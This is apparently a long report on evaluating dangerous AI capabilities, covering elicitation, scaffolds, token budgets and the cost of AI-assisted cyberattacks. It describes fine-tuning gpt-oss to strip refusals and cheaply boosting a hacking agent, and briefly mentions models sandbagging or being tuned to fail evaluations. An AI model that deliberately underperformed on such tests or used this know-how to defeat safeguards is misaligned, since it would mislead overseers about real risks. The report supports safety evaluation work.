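If the developer has set its danger level at 60%, the model is below it under the first two treatments and above it under the last. Dropping the tasks isn't one of METR's three remedies, and it overstates the model's ability if the agent tends to give up on hard tasks, because the 38 that remain are then easier than the original 50. Counting the failures as successes is the cautious choice for an evaluator who wants to rule out a danger, but it works poorly for tracking a trend, because a month with more bugs would look like a gain in ability.

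Rerunning the tasks after a repair is better than either treatment if the evaluator has the resources. If the agent then solves five of the 12, its score is 50%, with no assumptions about how those tasks would have gone. Evaluators should report which treatment they chose and how many runs it affected. They should also check how the failures were classified, because if four of the 12 were real, the 64% falls to 56%, back below the danger level.

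### Choosing what to change

The first things to adjust are prompts, tools and scaffolds, because anyone with ordinary access to a model can change them. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage the model to plan or break up a task, tools such as a command line or the internet, and scaffolds in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work. An evaluator who leaves these out needs a reason to think an attacker would not use them.

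Taking a model's best result from several attempts makes sense when an attacker could also try several times. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cases by whether the target can be reset. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of a program can start again as often as they like and will know when an attempt has worked, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Someone attacking a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, so the success rate of a single attempt matters more.

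Removing refusals is appropriate in almost any misuse test because attackers look for ways around them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, using the best available scaffolds. Evaluators still need to test the ordinary version to learn what users can get from the product as sold.

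Fine-tuning on the dangerous task costs more and requires access to the weights or to a training service. It is clearly worthwhile when attackers will have the same access. METR's guidelines recommend at least some fine-tuning in every case, partly because a developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails an evaluation's particular tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

None of this has to cost much. Wei and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end processor, worth less than $36, to improve a hacking agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely available model. The agent initially solved 58% of 36 puzzles from a high-school competition on the first attempt. Within that budget, the attacker could raise its performance by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

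The most effective method was to have the model read its own failed attempt and rewrite its instructions before trying again, which worked better than simply retrying. Fine-tuning the model on just 33 of its own successful runs also helped on new puzzles, but with longer training its attempts became more alike, so retrying helped less.

The headline comparison somewhat favors the attacker because it compares several attempts with a baseline of one. If the target allows only one try, the attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing and gained less within the same budget. The puzzles were easy and the model was far from the frontier, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over to a current model. Even so, evaluators who leave out a $36 improvement can hardly claim to have matched a criminal's efforts.

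### Two purposes of elicitation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes for elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might perform in deployment, where situations may bring out behaviour that the tests did not. Both rely on a substitute that is at least as dangerous as what it replaces. The first uses a team of testers in place of the attackers, and the second uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the model in place of the model itself.

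Human-bounding elicitation compares the labour and skill of the people testing a model with those of the people who might misuse it. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. If outsiders later publish a better scaffold that terrorists could use, the contractors can repeat the test with it. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a worrying result.

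Once outsiders hold the weights, a later test may reveal a danger that nobody can undo. The table compares the three kinds of access.

| Access | What an adversary can change | Effort needed in testing | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an interface | Prompts, tools, scaffolds and number of attempts; fine-tuning if the developer offers it | A skilled team with a version that does not refuse | Monitor use, retest, restrict or withdraw the model |
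| Stolen weights | Anything within one group's skill and budget | Fine-tuning on the dangerous task with at least the thief's resources, plus a margin for better methods | Very little about the stolen copy |
| Open weights | Anything, with each group building on others' work | The same fine-tuning, plus a forecast of what the public will discover | Nothing that recalls the copies |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet, because a developer can't hire a team more capable than everybody who does machine learning research, though it can hire one more capable than any likely terrorist.

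Evaluators have to justify generalization-bounding elicitation with arguments about the model, because there is no human opponent to outspend. One method is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with every request. That training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, as long as it includes some harmful requests. It is less likely to remove underperformance on only a few important tasks, including deliberate underperformance, which needs separate tests.

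The other method is to fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one and measure it on other tasks held back for testing. Redwood Research gives two main reasons why this can underestimate the model's capability. First, developers may have only ten or so relevant tasks, and if they train on five, the model may still underperform on one of the other five. Second, fine-tuning on human demonstrations teaches a model to work as people do, which may not be how it works best. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to copy those people might well have scored lower.

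### Fine-tuning for the worst case: gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and modify. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

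Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles and held out a professional-level set.

Performance in biology improved substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use the browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that task.

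The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model had never refused these tasks, and its most common failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning good approaches. Even after being trained with a browser, it did not try to use one in 74% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues also trained it on a stronger model's solutions and had it choose among several possible next steps, but none of their extra methods gained more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system.

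The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every test, and o3 was below the company's "High" capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area even after this training, and OpenAI released the original model.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and was limited to steps that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

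The review improved the elicitation. OpenAI corrected the protocol test, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and reran every model. It also added the training data on faulty protocols and published results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, so that readers could tell whether the model was unwilling or unable to do a task. The protocol test deserved the attention because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

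OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to give clear criteria for High capability. It said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders could therefore see how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the scores, but not what score would have stopped the release.

The exercise also did not cover anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker, as METR pointed out. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then build on. Wallace and colleagues listed other limits, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and no attempt to restore the biological data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The experiment is good evidence about one well-funded attacker in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what thousands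 of people might do with the model over several years.

### How much scaffolds matter

METR (2026) tested the common assumption that its time horizons are too low because it uses simple, general-purpose scaffolds, while developers have put great effort into their own coding products. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

For comparison, it had already measured Opus 4.5 in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in the Triframe scaffold. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. In preliminary data, each model performed better in the scaffold used to measure it than in the other one. Reviewers looked for cheating and rescored correct answers that the marking software had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks.

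The specialised products were not clearly better. When METR repeatedly resampled the data to see how much of the difference was due to chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off within its budget of 8 million tokens, so METR tried again with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed.

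A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that developers built these products for people who check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. The comparison is limited because METR adapted the two products only roughly and did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex. METR doubted that this version would have more than doubled the time horizon, but an uncertainty of up to a factor of two is large when a developer is close to a threshold.

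*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found bigger differences in a larger experiment. It tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, one had the model write a plan before carrying it out, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was only six points.

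Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Evaluators therefore can't assume that models will show their full capability without deliberate elicitation as they improve.

The 28-point difference leaves out many of Opus's runs in the structured scaffolds, which a software defect had interrupted. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The comparison is also imperfect because ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help more when the model isn't already planning on its own.

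The two experiments' results are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that all suited the model reasonably well, on mostly software tasks, whereas Starace's experiment included some that suited a model badly. An evaluator who has tried two or three good scaffolds may gain little from another, but one who has tried only one scaffold can't know whether it was good.

Older comparisons between light and heavy elicitation show gaps of similar size or larger. Starace cites one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. According to UK AISI, research suggests that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

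Academic studies are also a poor guide to what models can do, because they often test models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best available on Epoch AI's index, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Among papers that gave the date of their tests, the median gap was only 3.5 points. About a fifth of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. It is worth checking which model failed, and what help it had, before accepting a claim that AI cannot do something.

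### When to stop

Barnett and Thiergart's objection that someone else may find a better method still applies, however much an evaluator does. METR largely concedes this, noting that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring large gains within a week. It asks evaluators only to declare that they know of no method that would predictably do so. But an evaluation has to stop somewhere, and some stopping points are better than others.

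Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has stopped. An outsider can easily check such a plateau, but it holds only for what the evaluators varied. In the gpt-oss work, taking a vote among many copies of the model did not improve scores on biology questions, while fine-tuning raised the score on another biology test from zero to above the expert baseline. Someone who had tried only voting would have found a plateau and stopped. Small samples can also produce a plateau by chance, and UK AISI warns that its own plateaus under larger token budgets might shift with more data.

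Another approach, used by UK AISI, is to relate elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker. For misuse through an interface, this gives evaluators a sensible point at which to stop. However, they have to choose which attackers to consider and may leave out a relevant one, as the gpt-oss exercise did with the start-up. And when the concern is a model acting on its own, there is no attacker whose resources can serve as a guide.

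Safety margins are meant to cover the capability that testing fails to draw out, but nobody has a good general way to set them. Suppose the agent in the earlier example scores 64% and the danger level is 80%. The 16-point margin is smaller than the 28-point gap between Starace's scaffolds and the 29-point gap between light and heavy elicitation on SWE-bench Verified. A 30-point margin would cover both gaps, but not the 95-point gain from Project Naptime. METR made rough estimates of how much further effort might add, but it tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on fairly easy tasks, so the estimates are of little use for setting a margin today.

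An evaluator's own records may be a better guide to how large the margin should be. If three successive weeks of work on the development set raised the score by 20, six and one points, a modest margin is defensible. If the gains were eight, nine and ten points, the evaluators stopped because they ran out of time, and they should say so.

Evaluators can also invite other people to beat their score. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two hacking competitions to teams entering AI agents and offered a total of $7,500 in prizes. The agents ranked in the top 5% at an event with about 400 teams and in the top 10% at one with about 8,000. They propose such prizes as a supplement to in-house work. Prizes suit public models and harmless tasks best, since few developers would give strangers an unreleased model and ask them to draw out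 its dangerous capabilities.

With these methods, an evaluator can defend a claim such as "a skilled team with $1 million and the techniques public today would probably not get this model past 80%". This claim is weaker than an upper limit on the model's capability, and it goes out of date as techniques improve. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat the test in six months and add safeguards if the result has changed, but a developer that has published them can't add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded.

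## How much computing to allow, and what testing costs

An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a simulated attack gets the same score as one that never found a way in. Evaluators limit the tokens, steps, hours or dollars a run may use, but they often don't report the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined 61 papers, system cards, announcements and leaderboards for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and found that 42 gave no token limit.

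Even a stated limit can mislead, because evaluators count tokens differently. At each step an agent sends the model the record of its work so far, so in a long run the model rereads a lot of old text. Developers usually charge less for this repeated ("cached") text. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an experiment with a limit of 5 million tokens, counts one token of output as two tokens of new input, and a cached token as a tenth of one. A run with 4 million cached tokens, 800,000 tokens of new input and 200,000 of output would reach the limit if all tokens counted equally, but with these weights it uses only 1.6 million. The agent could therefore work about three times as long under the same nominal limit.

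### Capability as a curve

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. A capability curve shows how a model's score changes as evaluators allow more test-time compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, argues for reporting this curve instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

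Evaluators can measure success rates at many budgets with one set of runs if they give the agent a high token limit and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 15 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth is still failing at 50 million. The success rate is 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 10 million, 60% for 20 million and 80% for 50 million. An evaluator who had set a limit of 2.5 million would have reported 20%.

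This shortcut assumes that the agent works the same way whatever its budget. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a week may choose a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a day. Nobody knows how much this affects agents.

On AISI's hacking tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling, so one more doubling would raise the score to about 35% if the pattern held. The pattern has to end before the score reaches 100%. McFadyen and colleagues check for flattening over the last doubling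 before the token limit. They call the remaining growth weak if, at that slope, ten times as many tokens would add less than one point.

Decision-makers will still want a single number. METR's review lists several ways to get one from a curve, including the score at a fixed budget, the score where the curve levels off, and the spending needed to reach a given score. The score at a fixed budget is enough if the curve flattens early. If it doesn't, the spending needed to reach a dangerous score is a better guide to who could reach it.

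METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon" for AI research. Agents tend to get more done than people on a small budget and less on a large one, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which both get the same amount done. METR tried the idea on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated that each further 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

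### One long attempt or many short ones

An agent can use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. A long attempt gives it more time to explore and correct mistakes, while starting over may let it avoid a bad early decision.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs on the same total token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, models solved 42% of the tasks in one long run and 61% in at least one of ten short runs. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that models work on with a computer, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on the exam, but not until 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, because each attempt at a mathematics problem needs a lot of work before it makes progress.

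According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the institute's main statistic is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* runs. Pass@k rises quickly with *k*. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of solving a task in one run has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 independent runs.

Whether those 20 runs help an attacker depends on whether the attacker can recognise the one that worked. A hacker knows when a password opens an account. Someone with no training in biology who collects 20 laboratory procedures, each with a 5% chance of being right, can't tell which one is right. If they pick one at random, their chance is still 5%. If they can discard half of the wrong ones, it rises to about 9%. They could try all 20 in a laboratory, but this takes time and materials and may attract attention. They could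 also take a vote among the answers, but in experiments cited in METR's review, voting and automatic scoring stopped helping after several hundred samples.

The 64% also assumes that the runs are independent, which GPT-5's many all-or-nothing results on METR's tasks showed is often untrue.

Evaluators can unintentionally tell the agent when it has found a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when the software reported whether each one was right, and by 9 points without that feedback. Even the 9-point gain overstates the model's ability, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, whereas a real user would have to choose among the answers.

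### The UK institute's study

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran the experiments behind the institute's case for capability curves. They tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public benchmarks, using one simple ReAct scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without. When the record of a run grew too long, the model summarised it and continued.

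The researchers added earlier results from AISI's own hacking tests, in which ten models attempted a suite of 71 self-contained puzzles and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. In all, the study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Limit in the study (tokens) | Highest usual limit (tokens) | Gain between the two (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
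|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 10 million | 7.3 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 30 million | 16 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
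| AISI hacking puzzles | 71 | 50 million | not compared | not compared | not compared |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 100 million | not compared | not compared | not compared |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits. TerminalBench's gain looks tiny mainly because the researchers raised the highest usual limit by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in the token limit, its gain is almost as large as FrontierMath's, though the estimates for both vary widely between models.

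AISI's summary gives a much larger figure for the software benchmarks, a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Published limits for TerminalBench range from about 930,000 to 7.3 million tokens, so evaluators using the highest limits probably miss very little of that gain, while those using the lowest miss a good deal of it.

The hacking results matter most for catastrophic risk. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking puzzles (roughly six) only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. All ten models were still improving at the token limit. AISI thinks The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

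The token budget also changed AISI's estimate of the longest hacking tasks the best models can complete 80% of the time, from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so progress also looked faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

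The 14-hour figure deserves some caution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite in May 2026 took 12 hours, and that only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested.

According to the same article, AISI kept the 2.5-million limit, although it knew the limit understated what the models could do, because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The low limit also kept models comparable. That is reasonable for following a trend, but the resulting horizon is far too low as an estimate of what the models can do.

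More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, because the scaffold or the AI model that marked the answers could also have caused the HealthBench plateau. Extra tokens made little difference even on software tasks in METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon barely changed between 8 and 32 million tokens.

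When AISI looked at individual tasks, it found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. Token savings were less regular. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which the averages don't show.

### Why a fixed limit hits long tasks first

AISI compared tokens with human working time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, taking the cheapest successful run by any model on each. The relation is a power law:

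tokens needed = *a* × (human time)^*b*

Here *a* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task that takes people twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

(AISI also offers a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week. This is much steeper than its own fit. Going from a minute to an hour should multiply the tokens by 18 to 60, not by a thousand.)

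Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million then allows tasks of up to 2.5 hours if *b* is 1, and up to 3.7 hours if *b* is 0.7. The agent fails any longer task, however capable it is, but has more tokens than it needs for a ten-minute task. Raising the limit to 50 million would allow tasks at least 20 times as long. AISI's measured horizon grew only sevenfold, from two hours to 14, which suggests that agents also fail long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

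The true exponent may be higher than the fitted one, because tasks that needed more tokens than the limit allowed don't appear in the data. The relation is also loose for any single task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, experts' ratings of how long a task would take only weakly predicted the tokens used, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A loose relation is much easier to see over a wide range of task lengths. AISI's data run from very short tasks to very long ones, whereas nearly all the tasks in that study take a person less than four hours.

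Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing two reasons for spending more on compute. The first is that the task is longer. Longer tasks need more tokens for the same reason that they need more human hours, and the agent's cost can stay a constant fraction of the human cost. The second is to get a better result by spending more per unit of work, which has diminishing returns. An evaluator who raises the compute limit in proportion to task length is only giving the agent enough to finish.

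Many comparisons between AI agents and people don't give both the same amount of time. joelbkr mentions PaperBench in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce published machine-learning research. The human participants scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.

A sensible token limit is higher for tasks that take people longer, and it includes a margin of several times the expected use because some short tasks turn out to need many tokens.

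### The evaluator's bill

A single long run is fairly cheap. AISI reported in March 2026 that a hacking run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Citing one of AISI's papers, Bowley writes in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around ten hours.

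Evaluations are expensive because they require many runs. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five runs at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, for a total of 535 runs and up to 27 billion tokens. This would cost about $5,400 per model at AISI's average of $10 a run, and about $32,000 at the $60 maximum.

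Public comparisons of many models cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, which tested agents using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The average run cost less than $2, but the total covered only one pass through each benchmark. Eight passes, enough to tell how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000.

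Testing costs vary widely with the model and the scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%, while one built on GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the leaderboard's comparisons. High spending is therefore poor evidence that the evaluators elicited a model's full ability.

Tests of AI research have a further cost, because the agents need specialised processors to run their own experiments. Hugging Face puts one full PaperBench evaluation at about $9,500, of which $1,320 pays for another AI model to mark the work.

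Building a test can cost far more than running it. Developing *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, cost $11,364 in model usage alone. Experts took five months to build AISI's Zero Energy network, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), while the fastest successful run cost about $50. If only two engineers worked on it, at $10,000 a month each, their pay would have come to $100,000, enough for 2,000 such runs.

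Human baselines can cost even more. Suppose an evaluator wants to time three successful human attempts at each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours, pays $100 an hour, and half of all attempts fail, as roughly half did for Kwa and colleagues. Each successful attempt then costs $8,000, and all 60 cost $480,000. Five agent runs at each of the same tasks, at $60 a run, would cost $6,000. The evaluator can reuse the tasks and baselines for later models until the tasks leak or the models solve them all.

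Staff also have to adapt scaffolds, repair broken tasks and read transcripts, and repeat much of this for each model. No general figure exists for this work. METR hopes to finish an elicitation within a month, which implies at least several person-months for a small team. At the same $10,000 a month, that would cost more than AISI would spend on model usage in most of its evaluations.

### Ways to spend less

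The obvious way to cut testing costs is to use fewer tasks. Researchers have shrunk older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without much changing the ranking of models. For agents, Hugging Face reports savings of only 2 to 3.5 times from keeping just the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. This filter preserves the ranking but removes the tasks that no model has yet solved, which are the most likely to reveal a new danger.

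Keeping only the hardest tasks leaves room to measure stronger models, but without easy tasks, evaluators can't tell whether a low score means a weak model or a broken scaffold. Including a few easy tasks costs little and catches most broken scaffolds.

Evaluators can also stop repeating a task once the result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps sampling where a score is uncertain and stops where it is precise or has settled. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind it, reports that this removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs in an evaluation of 200 items with ten repeats each, which would leave 60 to 860 of the 2,000 runs.

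AISI tried the tool on public benchmarks such as mathematics and science questions. It can cut far fewer runs from an evaluation that plans only five long runs per task. It could also miss rare successes. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail 20 times in a row 82% of the time, and those failures could be mistaken for a settled result. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

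Evaluators can also save computing by giving many runs a low token limit and a few a high one. On The Last Ones, UK AISI averaged results for some older models over 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. This used at most 650 million tokens per model, compared with 1.5 billion for 15 full-length runs. With so few long runs, however, evaluators can miss the hardest successes. If each run had a 20% chance of finishing between 10 and 100 million tokens, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five did.

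Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on its March study, suggests setting the high limit by calculating the cost per success at several budgets and choosing the budget where it is lowest. This finds an efficient budget, but an evaluator trying to rule something out needs a different one. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each at a low limit and 10 succeed, and the same runs cost $10 each at a high limit and 25 succeed. A success costs $20 at the low limit and $40 at the high one, so the method favors the low limit. But testing only at that limit would miss 15 successes, and an attacker who needs only one may be willing to pay the extra.

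The largest saving would come from using short runs to forecast the results of longer ones. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 runs that they cut off at 1 million tokens, and could tell successive generations of AI models apart. Even if that means 20 runs for every task, the total is about 2 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the full evaluation. But they found it hard to predict which tasks a new model would solve for the first time. Short runs can therefore show that a model is better than the last one, and perhaps that it deserves a full test, but not which dangerous task it has just become able to do.

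AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by finding the point where more compute no longer helps a model solve more tasks. Only failures above this budget are good evidence about the model. Finding that point requires some expensive runs. On AISI's hacking puzzles, no model had reached it at 50 million tokens.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Thiergart work, finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time. An evaluator who keeps last year's limit to save money may miss a new model's improved ability to use more tokens.

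## Estimating what it would cost to use a model dangerously

Evaluators who find that a model can do something dangerous also need to estimate how much each success costs, because the price affects who can use the ability. Only governments and a few large companies can pay millions of dollars per success, but a great many criminals can pay a few hundred.

### From one attempt to one success

The cost of an attempt is the price of its tokens plus any other computing the agent uses. Attempts often fail, so an attacker cares more about the expected cost per success, the average amount they would spend before one attempt works. If attempts are independent, an agent with success rate *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

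expected cost per success = (cost per attempt + cost of checking the result) / success rate

Suppose each run of an AI agent costs $100 and a quarter of runs succeed. Each success then costs $400 on average, before any checking. A specialist who needs 20 hours for the same job at $100 an hour costs $2,000, so the agent does it for a fifth of the price. If the specialist has to spend half an hour checking each of the agent's attempts, the agent's cost per success rises to $600. But specialists also fail, and if only half of their attempts worked, the fair comparison would be between $600 and $4,000 per success.

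Someone with $400 can pay for four runs, which give a 68% chance of at least one success. A 90% chance takes about eight runs, or $800.

Repeating an attempt may not help if the agent always succeeds on some targets and never on others, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks. An attacker who will accept any company still pays $400 per success, but one who wants a particular company will either succeed for $100 or fail however much they spend.

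With few runs, the success rate is usually the most uncertain part of the estimate. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of that length with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. Mythos Preview had its own price, but at $85 per run, a success would have cost about $280. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, which would put the cost per success between $130 and almost $1,300.

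When every attempt fails, evaluators can only calculate a lower limit on the cost per success. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so a success probably costs more than a third of what the evaluators spent. The ten failed attacks at $50 each in the earlier example would show only that a success costs more than about $170. To show in this way that a success costs more than $1 million, evaluators would have to spend about $3 million on failed attempts.

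A better model can lower the cost per success even if its runs are no cheaper. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a test of attacks on real software and hardware. Success on the hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. If those rates applied to repeated attempts at one challenge, the expected number of attempts would fall from about six to fewer than three. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, so the cost per success cannot be calculated for that category.

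### The cost of breaking into Zero Energy

AISI published cost estimates with its Zero Energy results in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time as 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the model before it, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours.

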